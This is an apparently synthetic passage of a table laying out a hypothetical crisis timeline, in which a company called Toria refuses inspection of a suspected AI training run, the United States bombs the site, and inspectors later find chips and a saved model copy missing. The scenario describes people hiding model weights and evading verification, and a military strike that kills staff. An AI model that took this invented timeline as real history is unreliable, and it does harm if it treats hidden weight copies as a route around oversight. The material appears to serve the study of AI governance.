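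| 20 March | The United States complains. Toria has until 25 March to explain, and says the chips are serving customers. | The complaint warns the company, which can start hiding copies. |
| 26 March | The United States asks for a challenge inspection. | China could block it. |
| 29 March | China agrees. Toria has 24 hours to open the site, and refuses. | Toria may be protecting the run or only its secrets. |
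| 31 March | The United States stops chip exports to Toria and appeals to the Security Council. | The run has 27 days left, too few for sanctions to work. |
| 8 April | American missiles destroy the building, killing six staff. The hospitals lose their records for two days. | Patients may die, and Toria may shoot back. |
| 9 April | The United States publishes its statement. | It doesn't have to include the evidence. |
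| 20 April | Toria admits inspectors. They find that 1,000 chips and a copy of the model saved on 7 April are missing. | The missing chips could finish the run in about 104 days. |
| 2 May | Toria surrenders the chips. The technical body certifies that the project has ended. | The United States could veto the certificate, and a copy of the weights may survive. |
| 1 June | The council reviews the attack. China considers it disproportionate. | The American vote prevents a finding. |
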